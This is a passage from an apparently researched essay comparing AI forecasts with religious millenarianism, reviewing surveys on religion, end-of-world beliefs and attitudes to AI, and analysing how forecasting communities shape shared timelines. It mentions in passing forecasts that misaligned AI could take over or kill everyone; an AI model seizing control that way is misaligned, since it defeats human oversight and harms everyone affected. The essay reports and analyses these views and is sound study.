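CDAMM's *Millenarianism, millennialism, chiliasm and millenarism* explains that early scholars usually took collective salvation to mean that a select group would survive and be proved right. The AI forecasts include no such group. People who believe Kurzweil get no better place in the future he predicts than his critics do. Yudkowsky has written that everyone will die, even blameless children who had no say, and he expects to die with them.

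Thelot argues that AI futures do sort people, because only those with money and access will be able to upload their minds or leave the planet. This is a reasonable worry about inequality, but it describes sorting by wealth, regardless of belief, whereas in Revelation God judges the dead by what they have done.

One well-known idea about AI does sort people by their devotion. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after the member's username and a monster that kills people who see it. The idea frightened some people in the community, and some readers compared it with what they had heard about hell in Sunday school. But Yudkowsky, the community's most prominent member, banned discussion of it, saying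 that the post had caused some readers psychological harm and that he hoped its claims were false.

### How soon is soon

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. Few of the movements that Cohn studied would have considered forty years soon. But Kurzweil has kept the same date, so his singularity looks more imminent every year.

Kelly also made a more general objection, telling Gilman that the singularity will always seem about to happen because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before takeoff. He is right about a simple exponential, which has no point at which it suddenly turns upwards. If AI ability doubles every year, the curve from 2026 has the same shape as the curve from 2016, multiplied by 1,024.

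I. J. Good's argument can lead to a different kind of curve, because each improvement helps to produce the next one. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings is then

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

Physical limits would stop this growth well before ability became infinite, but the curve does take off at a particular date. Kelly's objection therefore works against people who only extend Moore's law, but is much weaker against people who expect AI to speed up its own development.

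### Whether a mechanism makes the difference

Believers in transformative AI often reply that they expect no miracle. They can name a physical mechanism, which consists of computer chips, training methods and AI systems that do research. This reply holds under Cohn's definition, because none of the five forecasts meets its last criterion, that the change be miraculous.

Superintelligence doesn't fit Wessinger's definition very well, even though it is superhuman almost by definition. *New Religious Movements* describes superhuman agents as beings that people normally can't see but that contact certain chosen individuals, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use today's AI systems. Most forecasters also don't think there is already a superhuman plan for people to follow, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to save anyone.

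Believers in flying saucers are also a problem for the reply, because they expect everything to happen by natural laws as well. A more relevant test is whether an outsider can check the steps. Much of the mechanism in *AI 2027* passes this test, because people can measure how fast computing power grows and how much AI speeds up research. Simulating the dead is much more doubtful, because it would require detailed information about how a person's brain worked, and that information seems to be lost for nearly everyone who has died.

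### Probabilities that change

Another difference is that many AI forecasters state probabilities and revise them. Someone who believes the end of the world is preordained has little reason to give it a 10% chance. In the adversarial collaboration, six of the eleven people who were most worried about AI lowered their estimates within eight weeks. Gilman reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Gilman also quotes Dario Amodei as saying there is "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". This is much vaguer than the 25% chance of extinction that the Forecasting Research Institute attributes to him.

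Putting numbers on a forecast doesn't make it well founded, and Gilman reports the complaint that Hubinger's was a guess. Changing one's beliefs in some way when a prediction fails isn't enough either. *New Religious Movements* describes the Solar Temple, a group that expected a New Age on earth. When it failed to arrive, members transferred their hopes to another planet, and many died in murders and suicides that they believed would take them there. Annie Besant trained a boy named Krishnamurti to become the World-Teacher, but in 1929 he dissolved the organisation that awaited him. According to Wessinger, Besant believed in him until she died.

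The worried participants who lowered their estimates behaved differently, in that they became less confident of the conclusion itself. This reply is weaker in Yudkowsky's case, because he gave a range of years only when an interviewer pressed him, and he said "everyone will die" rather than giving a probability.

### Building it or stopping it

New Savanna (2026), a personal blog, suggests that people who predict transformative AI also differ from members of earlier movements because they are often the ones building it. The Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, could only wait for him.

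Many millenarians have also thought that their own efforts would bring about the new world. This belief is essential to Wessinger's progressive type, and Mao tried to act on it through his government. Believing that one can prevent the disaster isn't unusual either. Wessinger uses the term *avertive apocalypticism* for groups that expect an imminent catastrophe but think they can stop it, for example by praying the rosary or chanting. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik calls it *avertive millennialism* if they also expect collective salvation afterward. The two endings of *AI 2027* broadly resemble this pattern, since people either fail to control AI and die, or succeed and enter an age of plenty.

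AI forecasters differ from these groups in how their actions are supposed to work. A government could slow AI development by restricting computer chips, and people who disagree about the danger could still agree that the restrictions had slowed it. People outside a group that chants to prevent nuclear war have no comparable reason to think the chanting works.

AI writers also differ on whether the outcome they predict can be prevented. According to Geraci, the ancient apocalypses treat the end as part of God's fixed plan, and Kurzweil and Moravec also think that progress makes the singularity inevitable. The biblical prophets, by contrast, often gave warnings. Lagerkvist and colleagues point out that their listeners still had some chance to avert the disaster, or at least to survive it. Yudkowsky says what will happen "if we go ahead", which is closer to Jeremiah than to Revelation. *Prophetic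 memory* treats prophets and apocalyptic writers largely together, which tends to obscure this distinction.

### Religious precedents for scepticism

The comparison with millenarianism is less impressive because the sceptics' views have religious precedents too. Svenungsson describes nineteenth-century American Christians who expected Christ to return only after believers had built a just society, and who therefore campaigned against slavery and founded schools. Anyone who expects steady improvement through human effort has something in common with them.

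Other sceptics resemble Augustine, who argued in the fifth century that the thousand years in Revelation stood for the ordinary age of the church, and that no perfect kingdom would exist on earth. Kelly, who is religious, also rejects worldly utopias. Gilman reports that Kelly calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects things to get slightly better while new problems keep appearing. Two thousand years of Christian thought contain so many views of the future that almost any forecast will resemble one of them. A likeness is therefore informative only if it is detailed, as it is in Geraci's comparison of Kurzweil with the apocalypses. Even a detailed likeness may not give any reason to doubt the forecast.

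### Whether the idea came from Christianity

Geraci goes further, arguing that belief in transcendent machines comes from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. Historians have had a similar argument about communism and Nazism. After the Second World War, the philosophers Karl Löwith and Eric Voegelin, and later Cohn, linked both movements to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages. Svenungsson explains that Voegelin relied on second-hand accounts and had not read Joachim's works. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg objected to this kind of argument because a resemblance between a medieval idea and a modern one doesn't prove that one produced the other, since later generations may inherit a problem and find their own answer.

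The historian Matthias Riedl then traced the idea from person to person. He found that radical Franciscans changed Joachim's teaching after his death, and that later writers increasingly imagined the new age as an uprising of the poor. Riedl followed these ideas to Thomas Müntzer, a preacher in sixteenth-century Germany, and then to Friedrich Engels, who presented Joachim and Müntzer as forerunners of communism. There was therefore a link between Joachim and Engels, but Joachim's later admirers knew little of what he had actually written.

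Gilman applies Voegelin's theory to AI companies. Voegelin thought that modern political movements were trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the final state of history in this world by human effort. Gilman thinks the heads of AI companies see their work this way, whether they expect abundance or extinction. This may fairly describe how some of them talk, but it doesn't show where they got the idea.

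The best-documented influences on the idea of the singularity are mathematicians. CDAMM quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of John von Neumann saying that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". Good then described machines that design better machines, and Vinge predicted when this would lead to a singularity. Any of these mathematicians might have absorbed Christian ideas without mentioning them, and Kurzweil uses religious language openly. But showing that the singularity descends from Christian ideas would require evidence that religion influenced the forecast itself, not only Kurzweil's wording.

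In *The politics of transhumanism and the techno‐millennial imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), Hughes describes the wish to transform human life and the human body as ancient and common to many cultures. Before the Enlightenment, people expressed it through religion and magical medicine, and afterwards some turned to science. Since then, technological utopians have sometimes borrowed from religious millenarians and often fought them. If Hughes is right, Christianity is one of several ways this wish could have reached Silicon Valley.

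### The comparison with Japan

Japan offers a partial test because it has an advanced robotics industry and a mainly Buddhist and Shinto religious heritage. Geraci argues that Japanese people tend to welcome robots into ordinary life and do not expect them to bring about the end of an age. In Shinto, natural and man-made objects can have a sacred power, or *kami*. Shinto priests often performed rituals for factories' first industrial robots, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist statue. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he doesn't claim to know that a robot could ever be conscious.

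These examples support the claim that culture affects how people imagine intelligent machines, but they are much weaker evidence that Christianity produced the idea of the singularity. Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, including their films, labour markets and military history. The comparison also pairs Japanese attitudes to robots with American books about superintelligence, a different subject.

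Japan has also had apocalyptic movements. Aum Shinrikyō, the group that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had scientists in its inner circle. *New Religious Movements* reports that its followers saw their leader as both an enlightened Buddha and the suffering Lamb of Christianity, and expected him to create a Buddhist kingdom. Some of these ideas came from Christianity, but Buddhists in several countries have long awaited a future Buddha named Maitreya, and some have rebelled in the hope that he had come. People without a Christian heritage can therefore still have millenarian ideas.

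The surveys by Grace and colleagues are also some evidence against a simple theory that these expectations descend from Christian ones. AI researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level machines much sooner than those with one from North America. This hardly refutes Geraci, since the surveys covered dates and not salvation, and Asia is much larger than Japan. But it suggests that a Christian culture isn't necessary for expecting powerful AI soon.

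A comparison within one country would be a better test. If apocalyptic Christianity is the source of these expectations, Americans who grew up in apocalyptic churches should find the singularity more plausible than other Americans with the same education do, even if they have since left the church.

### What the belief does for people

Expecting a singularity could meet the same needs as a religion without a historical connection to one. Wessinger thinks millennial movements express people's hopes, their fear of death and their desire to end suffering for a whole group. These motives are easy to find in Kurzweil, who promises an end to death.

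The anthropologist Beth Singler looked for these expectations among less famous people. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where the audience of about sixty was mostly young men studying philosophy or science. One speaker told them they had an urgent duty to end suffering and should do more than write journal articles. When Singler suggested that their search for the ultimate good sounded like religious talk about God, they strongly denied it. She also studied LessWrong, where she found an example of despair in Roko's basilisk. In her view, the hope at the conference and the despair on LessWrong both came from anxiety and led to calls for action.

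Fieldwork like this can show what people say to one another and how they react to a challenge, but it can't easily show that anxiety produced their beliefs, because people who expect a disaster will be anxious as a result. A small conference and a frightening forum thread may also not reflect how most AI forecasters feel.

Extinction forecasts are especially hard to explain as a comfort, since they offer no relief from death, but they might still give people a sense of purpose. Wessinger describes what Jacqueline Stone calls "managed millennialism", in which believers expect salvation soon enough for their own efforts to matter but not so soon that it disrupts daily life. Forecasters who put transformative AI about twenty years away are in much the same position, because the work seems urgent and they can still plan a career. This does not apply to those who expect it next year, some of whom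 have good reason to hope they are wrong.

Psychologists could test whether belief in the singularity relieves fear of death by asking a random half of a group to think about their own death, and then asking everyone how likely the singularity is. If the belief does relieve this fear, those who thought about dying should find the singularity more likely. The experiment should also include forecasts of extinction and of gradual change, since the thought that life will go on much as before may be comforting too.

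## Religious and end-of-the-world beliefs among the public

Scholars who compare AI forecasts with religion mostly study the writings of a few famous people. Surveys of the public can show whether people with strong beliefs about God or the end of the world also have unusual expectations of AI. Researchers have decent evidence about how end-of-the-world beliefs relate to views of global risks in general. They know less about how religion relates to worry over AI, and very little about how it relates to when people expect transformative AI to arrive.

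### Five dimensions of the end

Psychologists had usually treated belief in the end of the world as having a single dimension, and asked mainly whether people thought the end was near. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, suspected that other beliefs mattered too, such as who people think will cause the end and whether they think it will be good. In six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, they developed a 25-item questionnaire that scores people's beliefs on five dimensions.

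The main study followed in mid-2025, after the researchers had published their hypothesis and analysis plan. They recruited 1,409 American adults from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the non-religious. Each person filled in the questionnaire and then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate.

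Survey respondents also said whether they would support extreme action against the problem. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the options included spending 10% of US GDP on it, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

| Dimension | What it measures | What high scorers tended to think about their assigned risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | It is severe, and extreme action is justified |
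| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | It is severe |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Extreme action is less justified |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | Its harm is more tolerable, yet extreme action is justified |
| Emotional tone | Whether the end will ultimately be good or bad (high means good) | Its harm is more tolerable, yet extreme action is justified |

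StudyFinds reports that these beliefs explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Those are respectable figures for a psychological questionnaire, but they leave a lot unexplained. Someone who used the scores to guess each person's severity rating would typically make errors about

√(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.92

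times as large as someone who guessed the average for everybody, which is an improvement of only 8%.

The study is correlational, so it can't show that end-of-world beliefs change how people respond to risks. For two of the dimensions, people's views of the risks could easily shape their beliefs instead. A person worried about nuclear war will rate it as severe, and may for the same reason expect people to bring about the end soon. This is less plausible for belief in a divine cause, because opposing martial law is unlikely to lead someone to believe in prophecy. The links also held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

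Billet and colleagues were puzzled that people who thought the end would be good were more supportive of drastic measures to prevent disasters. Billet partly explained this to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) by saying that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and think their own actions matter, can tolerate threats that distress others. This explains their tolerance better than their support for drastic measures. Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. They would then score high on most of the dimensions and endorse extreme action, and controlling for fundamentalism wouldn't remove the effect.

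### Who expects the end, and how many

Evangelicals scored highest among the Christian groups on closeness, divine cause and positive tone. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five dimensions. The non-religious scored lowest on closeness and divine cause but were about as likely as everyone else to think humans could cause the end. In most groups, younger people held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people. But the beliefs didn't weaken with age among evangelicals, and they seemed to grow stronger with age among Muslims.

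An earlier and much smaller study, *Apocalypse now?* (2012), also found that religious students were significantly more likely than others to think they would personally witness the end of the world. Psychologists at Kent State University asked 142 undergraduates about the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end on 21 December 2012, before and after the students wrote about four troubling events, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina.

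Nearly a third of the participants in Billet and colleagues' main study said the world would end in their lifetime. The share may be lower in the country as a whole, because the researchers recruited people for religious variety and two of their groups, evangelicals and Muslims, scored particularly high. In a LifeWay Research poll of 1,600 people that used almost the same wording, only 11% agreed, according to ChurchLeaders' *Most Don't Expect Doomsday Any Time Soon*.

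Survey answers about the end of the world depend on the wording of the question as much as answers about AI do. In April 2022, 39% of 10,156 American adults told the Pew Research Center that "we are living in the end times", including 76% of people in historically Black Protestant churches, 63% of evangelicals and 23% of people with no religion. But only 10% of adults in the same survey thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Among evangelicals, 21% thought so and half weren't sure. Many Christians evidently believe that the end times have begun but don't expect to live to see them finish.

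Pew also asked what the world will be like just before Jesus returns. About 20% of adults said conditions would get worse until humanity reached a low point, and 3% said they would improve until there was peace and prosperity. A third expected Jesus to return but said nobody can know what will happen before then. Among Americans with a definite view, catastrophic millenarianism is therefore far more common than progressive millenarianism.

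People also mean different things by "the end of the world". Billet told DW that some mean human extinction, some the destruction of the planet, and others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia. Somebody who expected a singularity with a happy outcome in 2045 could therefore agree that the world will end in their lifetime. On the five dimensions, they would resemble an evangelical in closeness and tone but not in cause.

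### What the study asked about AI

AI had only a small part in the study. DW lists it alongside disinformation as an example of a technological risk, so participants thinking about faked photographs and those thinking about superintelligence would have rated the same category. The ratings covered severity, tolerance and support for action, but not when powerful AI will arrive.

The sample is also too small to learn much about whether, for example, evangelicals respond to AI differently from Catholics. If the five risks were assigned equally often, about 280 people read about technology, or fewer than 50 from each religious group on average.

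Billet told DW that people who think the end is near tend to see climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about other dangers. A general belief that the world is fragile could explain both results.

### Belief in an immortal soul

Religious people may also find a prediction of human extinction easier to accept, because they expect to survive it in another form. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues tested this idea in five studies, reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016). They distinguished literal immortality, in which the soul lives on, from symbolic immortality, in which a person lives on through other people's memories or lasting work. Human extinction would end symbolic immortality but not literal immortality.

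In the first study, participants read an article predicting the end of humanity, and those who firmly believed in a soul resisted it less. To check whether believers simply trusted science articles more, the researchers also gave the 81 participants in the second study an unrelated article. Levesque (2016), writing for the news site PsyPost, reports that believers and non-believers accepted the unrelated article about equally, while believers again accepted the prediction more readily.

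In the third study, some of the 80 participants first filled in a questionnaire that made them think about symbolic immortality. Firm believers in a soul were less likely to agree with the article if they had filled in the questionnaire. The fourth study, with 144 participants, added groups that thought about their own death or about severe dental pain. Believers agreed with the article least after thinking about symbolic immortality, so the effect wasn't just a reaction to an unpleasant subject or a reminder of death.

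In the last study, with 74 participants, Lifshin and colleagues moved the disaster 50 to 200 years into the future, so that it would not kill anyone the participants knew or even their likely grandchildren. Both effects remained, which suggests that people weren't only worried about their families.

Only part of this evidence is experimental. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to believe in a soul, so believers may have differed from the other participants in more than that belief. They did control who thought about symbolic immortality, but dividing 80 people by belief and by questionnaire left only about 20 in each group. Other psychologists have also failed to replicate many experiments of this kind from that period.

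If the finding applies to AI, religious people should be less inclined than others to dismiss a forecast of extinction. People who hope to be remembered for their work, possibly including many AI researchers, would have more reason to resist one. But people who accept that a disaster is coming may not want to prevent it. In Billet and colleagues' study, those who expected God to end the world were the least willing to support extreme action.

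### Religion and worry about AI

In June 2026, 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Religious people seem to be slightly more worried about AI than others, though not more opposed to it.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Participants rated how religious they were and how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI, both on scales from 1 to 7. Each extra point of religiosity was associated with 0.08 more points of concern. A very religious person would therefore score about half a point higher (6 × 0.08 = 0.48) than someone not religious at all but similar in the other respects measured. For comparison, women scored 0.27 points higher than men.

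Religiosity had no clear link with support for developing AI, or with whether people thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The eight worries included robot carers for the elderly, faked election photographs and lost jobs. Someone can dislike all of these without wanting AI development to stop, which may explain the lack of a clear link. None of the worries was about human extinction, and the closest was that robots might become conscious. Palm and colleagues also held trust in science constant, which would hide some of religion's influence if religion affects attitudes to AI partly by reducing trust in science.

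Other studies have found mixed links between religion and attitudes to AI. Palm and colleagues mention research on Polish students in which the strongly religious were more likely to fear AI, and a separate study in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* found that more religious students in Poland and the United Kingdom expressed more trust in AI. These results don't necessarily conflict, since fear and trust aren't exact opposites and students are an unusual group, but they give little support to any simple rule.

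Polls of churchgoers show more worry, although much of it is about the church. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 67% of churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% of those without. In a poll by Barna, a firm that studies religion, 94% of Protestant pastors were concerned that AI could misinterpret Scripture, as were 83% of practising Christians and 74% of all adults (Christianity Daily, *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*).

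Yet practising Christians were also a little more likely than non-Christians to trust spiritual advice from AI. Christianity Daily reports that in a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults, 34% of practising Christians and 27% of non-Christians agreed that such advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Someone who worries about AI misreading the Bible may think of it as a faulty reference book and have no opinion about an intelligence explosion.

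### Religion and dates

Nobody seems to have published separate AGI forecasts for religious and non-religious people, so it is unknown whether religious people expect AGI sooner or later than others. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that American adults as a whole, surveyed in 2023, expected the first AGI within two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence within five. The gap between AGI and human-level AI suggests that many of them were unsure what the terms meant.

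The nearest thing to a test is a survey about AI with *subjective experience*, meaning AI that perceives and feels things from its own point of view. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which such AI would be 50% likely to exist. Religiosity did not significantly predict people's dates in either group. The only trait that did was AI use among the researchers, with heavier users giving earlier dates.

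This result is weak evidence that religion makes no difference. A few members of the public named years so far in the future that the average answer was 2179, and with answers that scattered, the analysis could easily have missed a gap of ten or twenty years. People asked for a year also couldn't answer "never", so a believer who thinks that only God can create a mind would still have had to name one. A forecast of conscious AI also isn't a forecast of AGI, because a machine might do every job without feeling anything.

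Religion was more closely linked to what people wanted governments to do. Members of the public who were more religious were more in favour of regulating AI with subjective experience now, and of banning it. Among AI researchers, the more religious were more likely to say that governments should encourage its development. Some of these links may be due to chance, because Dreksler and colleagues made many comparisons.

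Future surveys of when people expect AGI will also have to account for AI's effect on religion. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences. Those who read about AI then expressed weaker religious conviction. If regular exposure to AI has the same effect, people who follow the technology closely could become less religious and also expect AGI sooner. A survey would then find that religious people gave later dates, even if their faith did not influence their forecasts.

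## How communities form and keep shared expectations

The people around someone may well affect when they expect powerful AI, though researchers have found little sign that religion does. During 2024, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for AGI from 2038 to 2035. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he says he has forgotten why, but thinks it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have known things he didn't, or he may just have got used to the way they talked.

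### From mailing lists to AI companies

People who expected sudden change from AI found one another online before they had institutions. In the 1990s, transhumanists debated superintelligence on the Extropians mailing list, where Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky posted. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better, and many of its members, often called rationalists, came to share his fear of AI. Their social circles overlapped with those of effective altruists. Over the next decade, people from both movements founded or joined AI safety organisations and took jobs at leading AI companies.

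Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe these overlapping groups as a single "epistemic community", one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers other members have posted. By then, most people the student might ask for a second opinion would have read the same things.

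Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, took a similar path. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him about a year later, and he left in 2024 and founded the project. His median date for AGI moved from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI. The change might reflect what he saw there, what his new colleagues believed, or the progress that everyone saw that year.

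Some members of these communities worry about how closed the communities are. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, researchers escaped some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths. In *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a discussion among effective altruists, one writer cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks the movement relies too much on blogs and forums and too little on the scrutiny of academic publishing.

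Members don't all agree, though. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Many thought the main danger was that AI with the wrong goals would take over. But another account of the same interviews, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, reports more opposition to such standard views than the interviewer expected. Some interviewees complained that the community was insular and lacked independent thought. The interviewer had asked interviewees not to defer to others, so they may have sounded more independent than they are in their daily work.

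Sceptics also have communities. Many of AI's critics belong to the field of AI ethics, which concentrates on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author papers within their own field, and few researchers connect the two. Critics also share sources. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on Ahmed and colleagues for its account of what safety researchers believe. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics said that they would be swayed more by superforecasters changing their minds than by almost anything else.

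Ethnographers seem to have paid much less attention to sceptics than to believers when studying how people recruit, what they read and whom they trust. This can make believers look more tribal, compared with sceptics, than they are. Critics of AI hype who start to worry about extinction may lose as many friends as safety researchers who stop worrying about it.

### Learning from others and fitting in

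*Deference* means adopting a belief because people one trusts hold it. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people go along with a group. *Informational influence* changes people's beliefs because they think others may know something they don't. *Normative influence* leads people to go along because they would lose approval or standing if they disagreed, and it may change only what they say.

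Forecasters sometimes describe informational influence openly. In August 2026 Kokotajlo needed to estimate how fast AI's boost to programmers' speed was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the boost was doubling about every 3.6 months. He used five months instead, which made his forecast later. The AI Futures Project explains that he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

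The project also gives a little weight to AI company researchers who expect AI to automate their work soon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) argues that if nobody at the companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The fact that some people do expect it must therefore count in its favour. This is valid, but the effect may be tiny, because companies with thousands of employees will nearly always have some who expect it. Suppose there is a 99% chance of finding such people if automation is coming by 2029, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Finding them should then raise a 50% estimate only to

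0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

Normative influence is harder to document, because people rarely announce that they are hiding their views. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of portraits of people in San Francisco Bay Area communities, describes a man called Adrian who became more reserved after getting odd looks at parties when he raised certain topics. He thinks by free association and drafts his LessWrong posts that way, then restructures them and adds citations to suit the forum. His case shows how a group can look more uniform than it is, though it doesn't concern predictions of when transformative AI will arrive.

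### One institute's numbers

A 2021 survey shows how much opinion can differ between institutions. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked researchers on long-term AI topics how likely AI systems were to make the future drastically worse than it could have been by not doing what the people deploying them intended. He received 44 responses.

| Stated affiliation | Average | Median |
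|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| Any other organisation (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| None given (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |

Without the five people from MIRI, the overall average would have been about 35%. That figure may still include some MIRI staff, because people could leave their affiliation blank.

We can't determine from the survey why MIRI's numbers are so high, because people answered it only once, after they had joined. Selection and better knowledge could each explain the gap, as they could AGI researchers' early dates. Staff may also have persuaded one another, and those who came to disagree may have left before the survey.

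Another survey of similar researchers that year, with 75 respondents, found much lower estimates, with an average of 23% and a median of 10%. Its question covered misuse of AI as well as systems that went wrong, which should have raised the estimates, if anything. One possible reason for the difference is that only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer came from MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The format may also have mattered, since respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger's respondents may also have known his views, which could have made high answers feel more acceptable.

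People who discussed the results online also described pressure to give *lower* numbers. One had felt uneasy about giving honest probabilities in an earlier survey, even though it was probably anonymous, because they feared making the community look weird. Bensinger suggested that people who call a risk unlikely but worth attention sound like sober scientists, while those who call it likely sound like crackpots. If so, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. But another participant pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates than Bensinger's, so the evidence is mixed.

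### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

Even people who only want to be right can mislead one another. In the early 1990s, economists described one way this happens and called it an *information cascade*.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to come early or late. Each person studies the question alone and gets evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They then take turns announcing "early" or "late", having heard the earlier announcements but not the reasons for them.

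Ines goes first and says "early", so everyone knows what her evidence was. Jun's evidence also points to early, and he says so. Kofi's evidence points to late. He now knows of two pieces of evidence for early and one for late, all equally reliable. The late piece cancels out one of the early ones, which leaves a 70% chance of early, so he says "early" despite his own evidence. He would have said the same if his evidence had pointed to early, so Lena learns nothing from his announcement. She is in the same position he was, and so is everyone after her.

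If Jun's evidence had disagreed with Ines's, he would have faced a tie. Assume that people in a tie go with their own evidence. The two announcements would then cancel out, and Kofi would start afresh as if he were first. So for each pair, the chances are:

both right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

split: 0.42.

A split only delays the cascade. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore

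0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%.

Adding more people doesn't help, because even a thousand would still be relying on two people's evidence. If just 21 people voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

Forecasters can avoid this trap by giving probabilities. Ines would say 70% and Jun about 84%, and Kofi, whose evidence disagrees, would bring it back down to 70%. Lena could then work out what Kofi had found. Giving reasons helps even more. Both habits are common on LessWrong and in forecasting groups, so pure cascades are probably rarer there than in places where people only say they have "short timelines" or that AGI is "decades away". Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence, which one good piece of public evidence can outweigh.

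### Ten opinions from one source

A related mistake is to count people who rely on the same evidence as if each had evidence of their own. Suppose that ten people say AGI will come early, and each is right 70% of the time. If they reached their views separately, someone who began at even odds should multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3 for each of them:

(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1,

or about 99.98%. If all ten simply trusted the same report, and the report is right 70% of the time, the correct answer is 70%.

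Most real groups fall between these extremes. If ten forecasters' errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as accurate as the average of

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent forecasters.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people then revised their timelines. The AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Good evidence should influence everyone who reads it, so the shared reaction isn't suspicious in itself. But a reader who treated the three revised forecasts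 as independent evidence would count much of METR's evidence three times.

Writers can also share underlying evidence, which readers are less likely to notice. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) says that two explainers of the METR report, Tadepalli's own and one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, both used a figure from informal Slack polls. Anthropic's staff had used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the reported speedup had reached 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

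Tadepalli later calculated that, on his assumptions, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's researchers could fall back on an older model, GPT-5.2. Both explainers relied partly on the same set of emoji, so anyone who felt more confident because they agreed would have been partly counting the same evidence twice.

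### The argument about deferring

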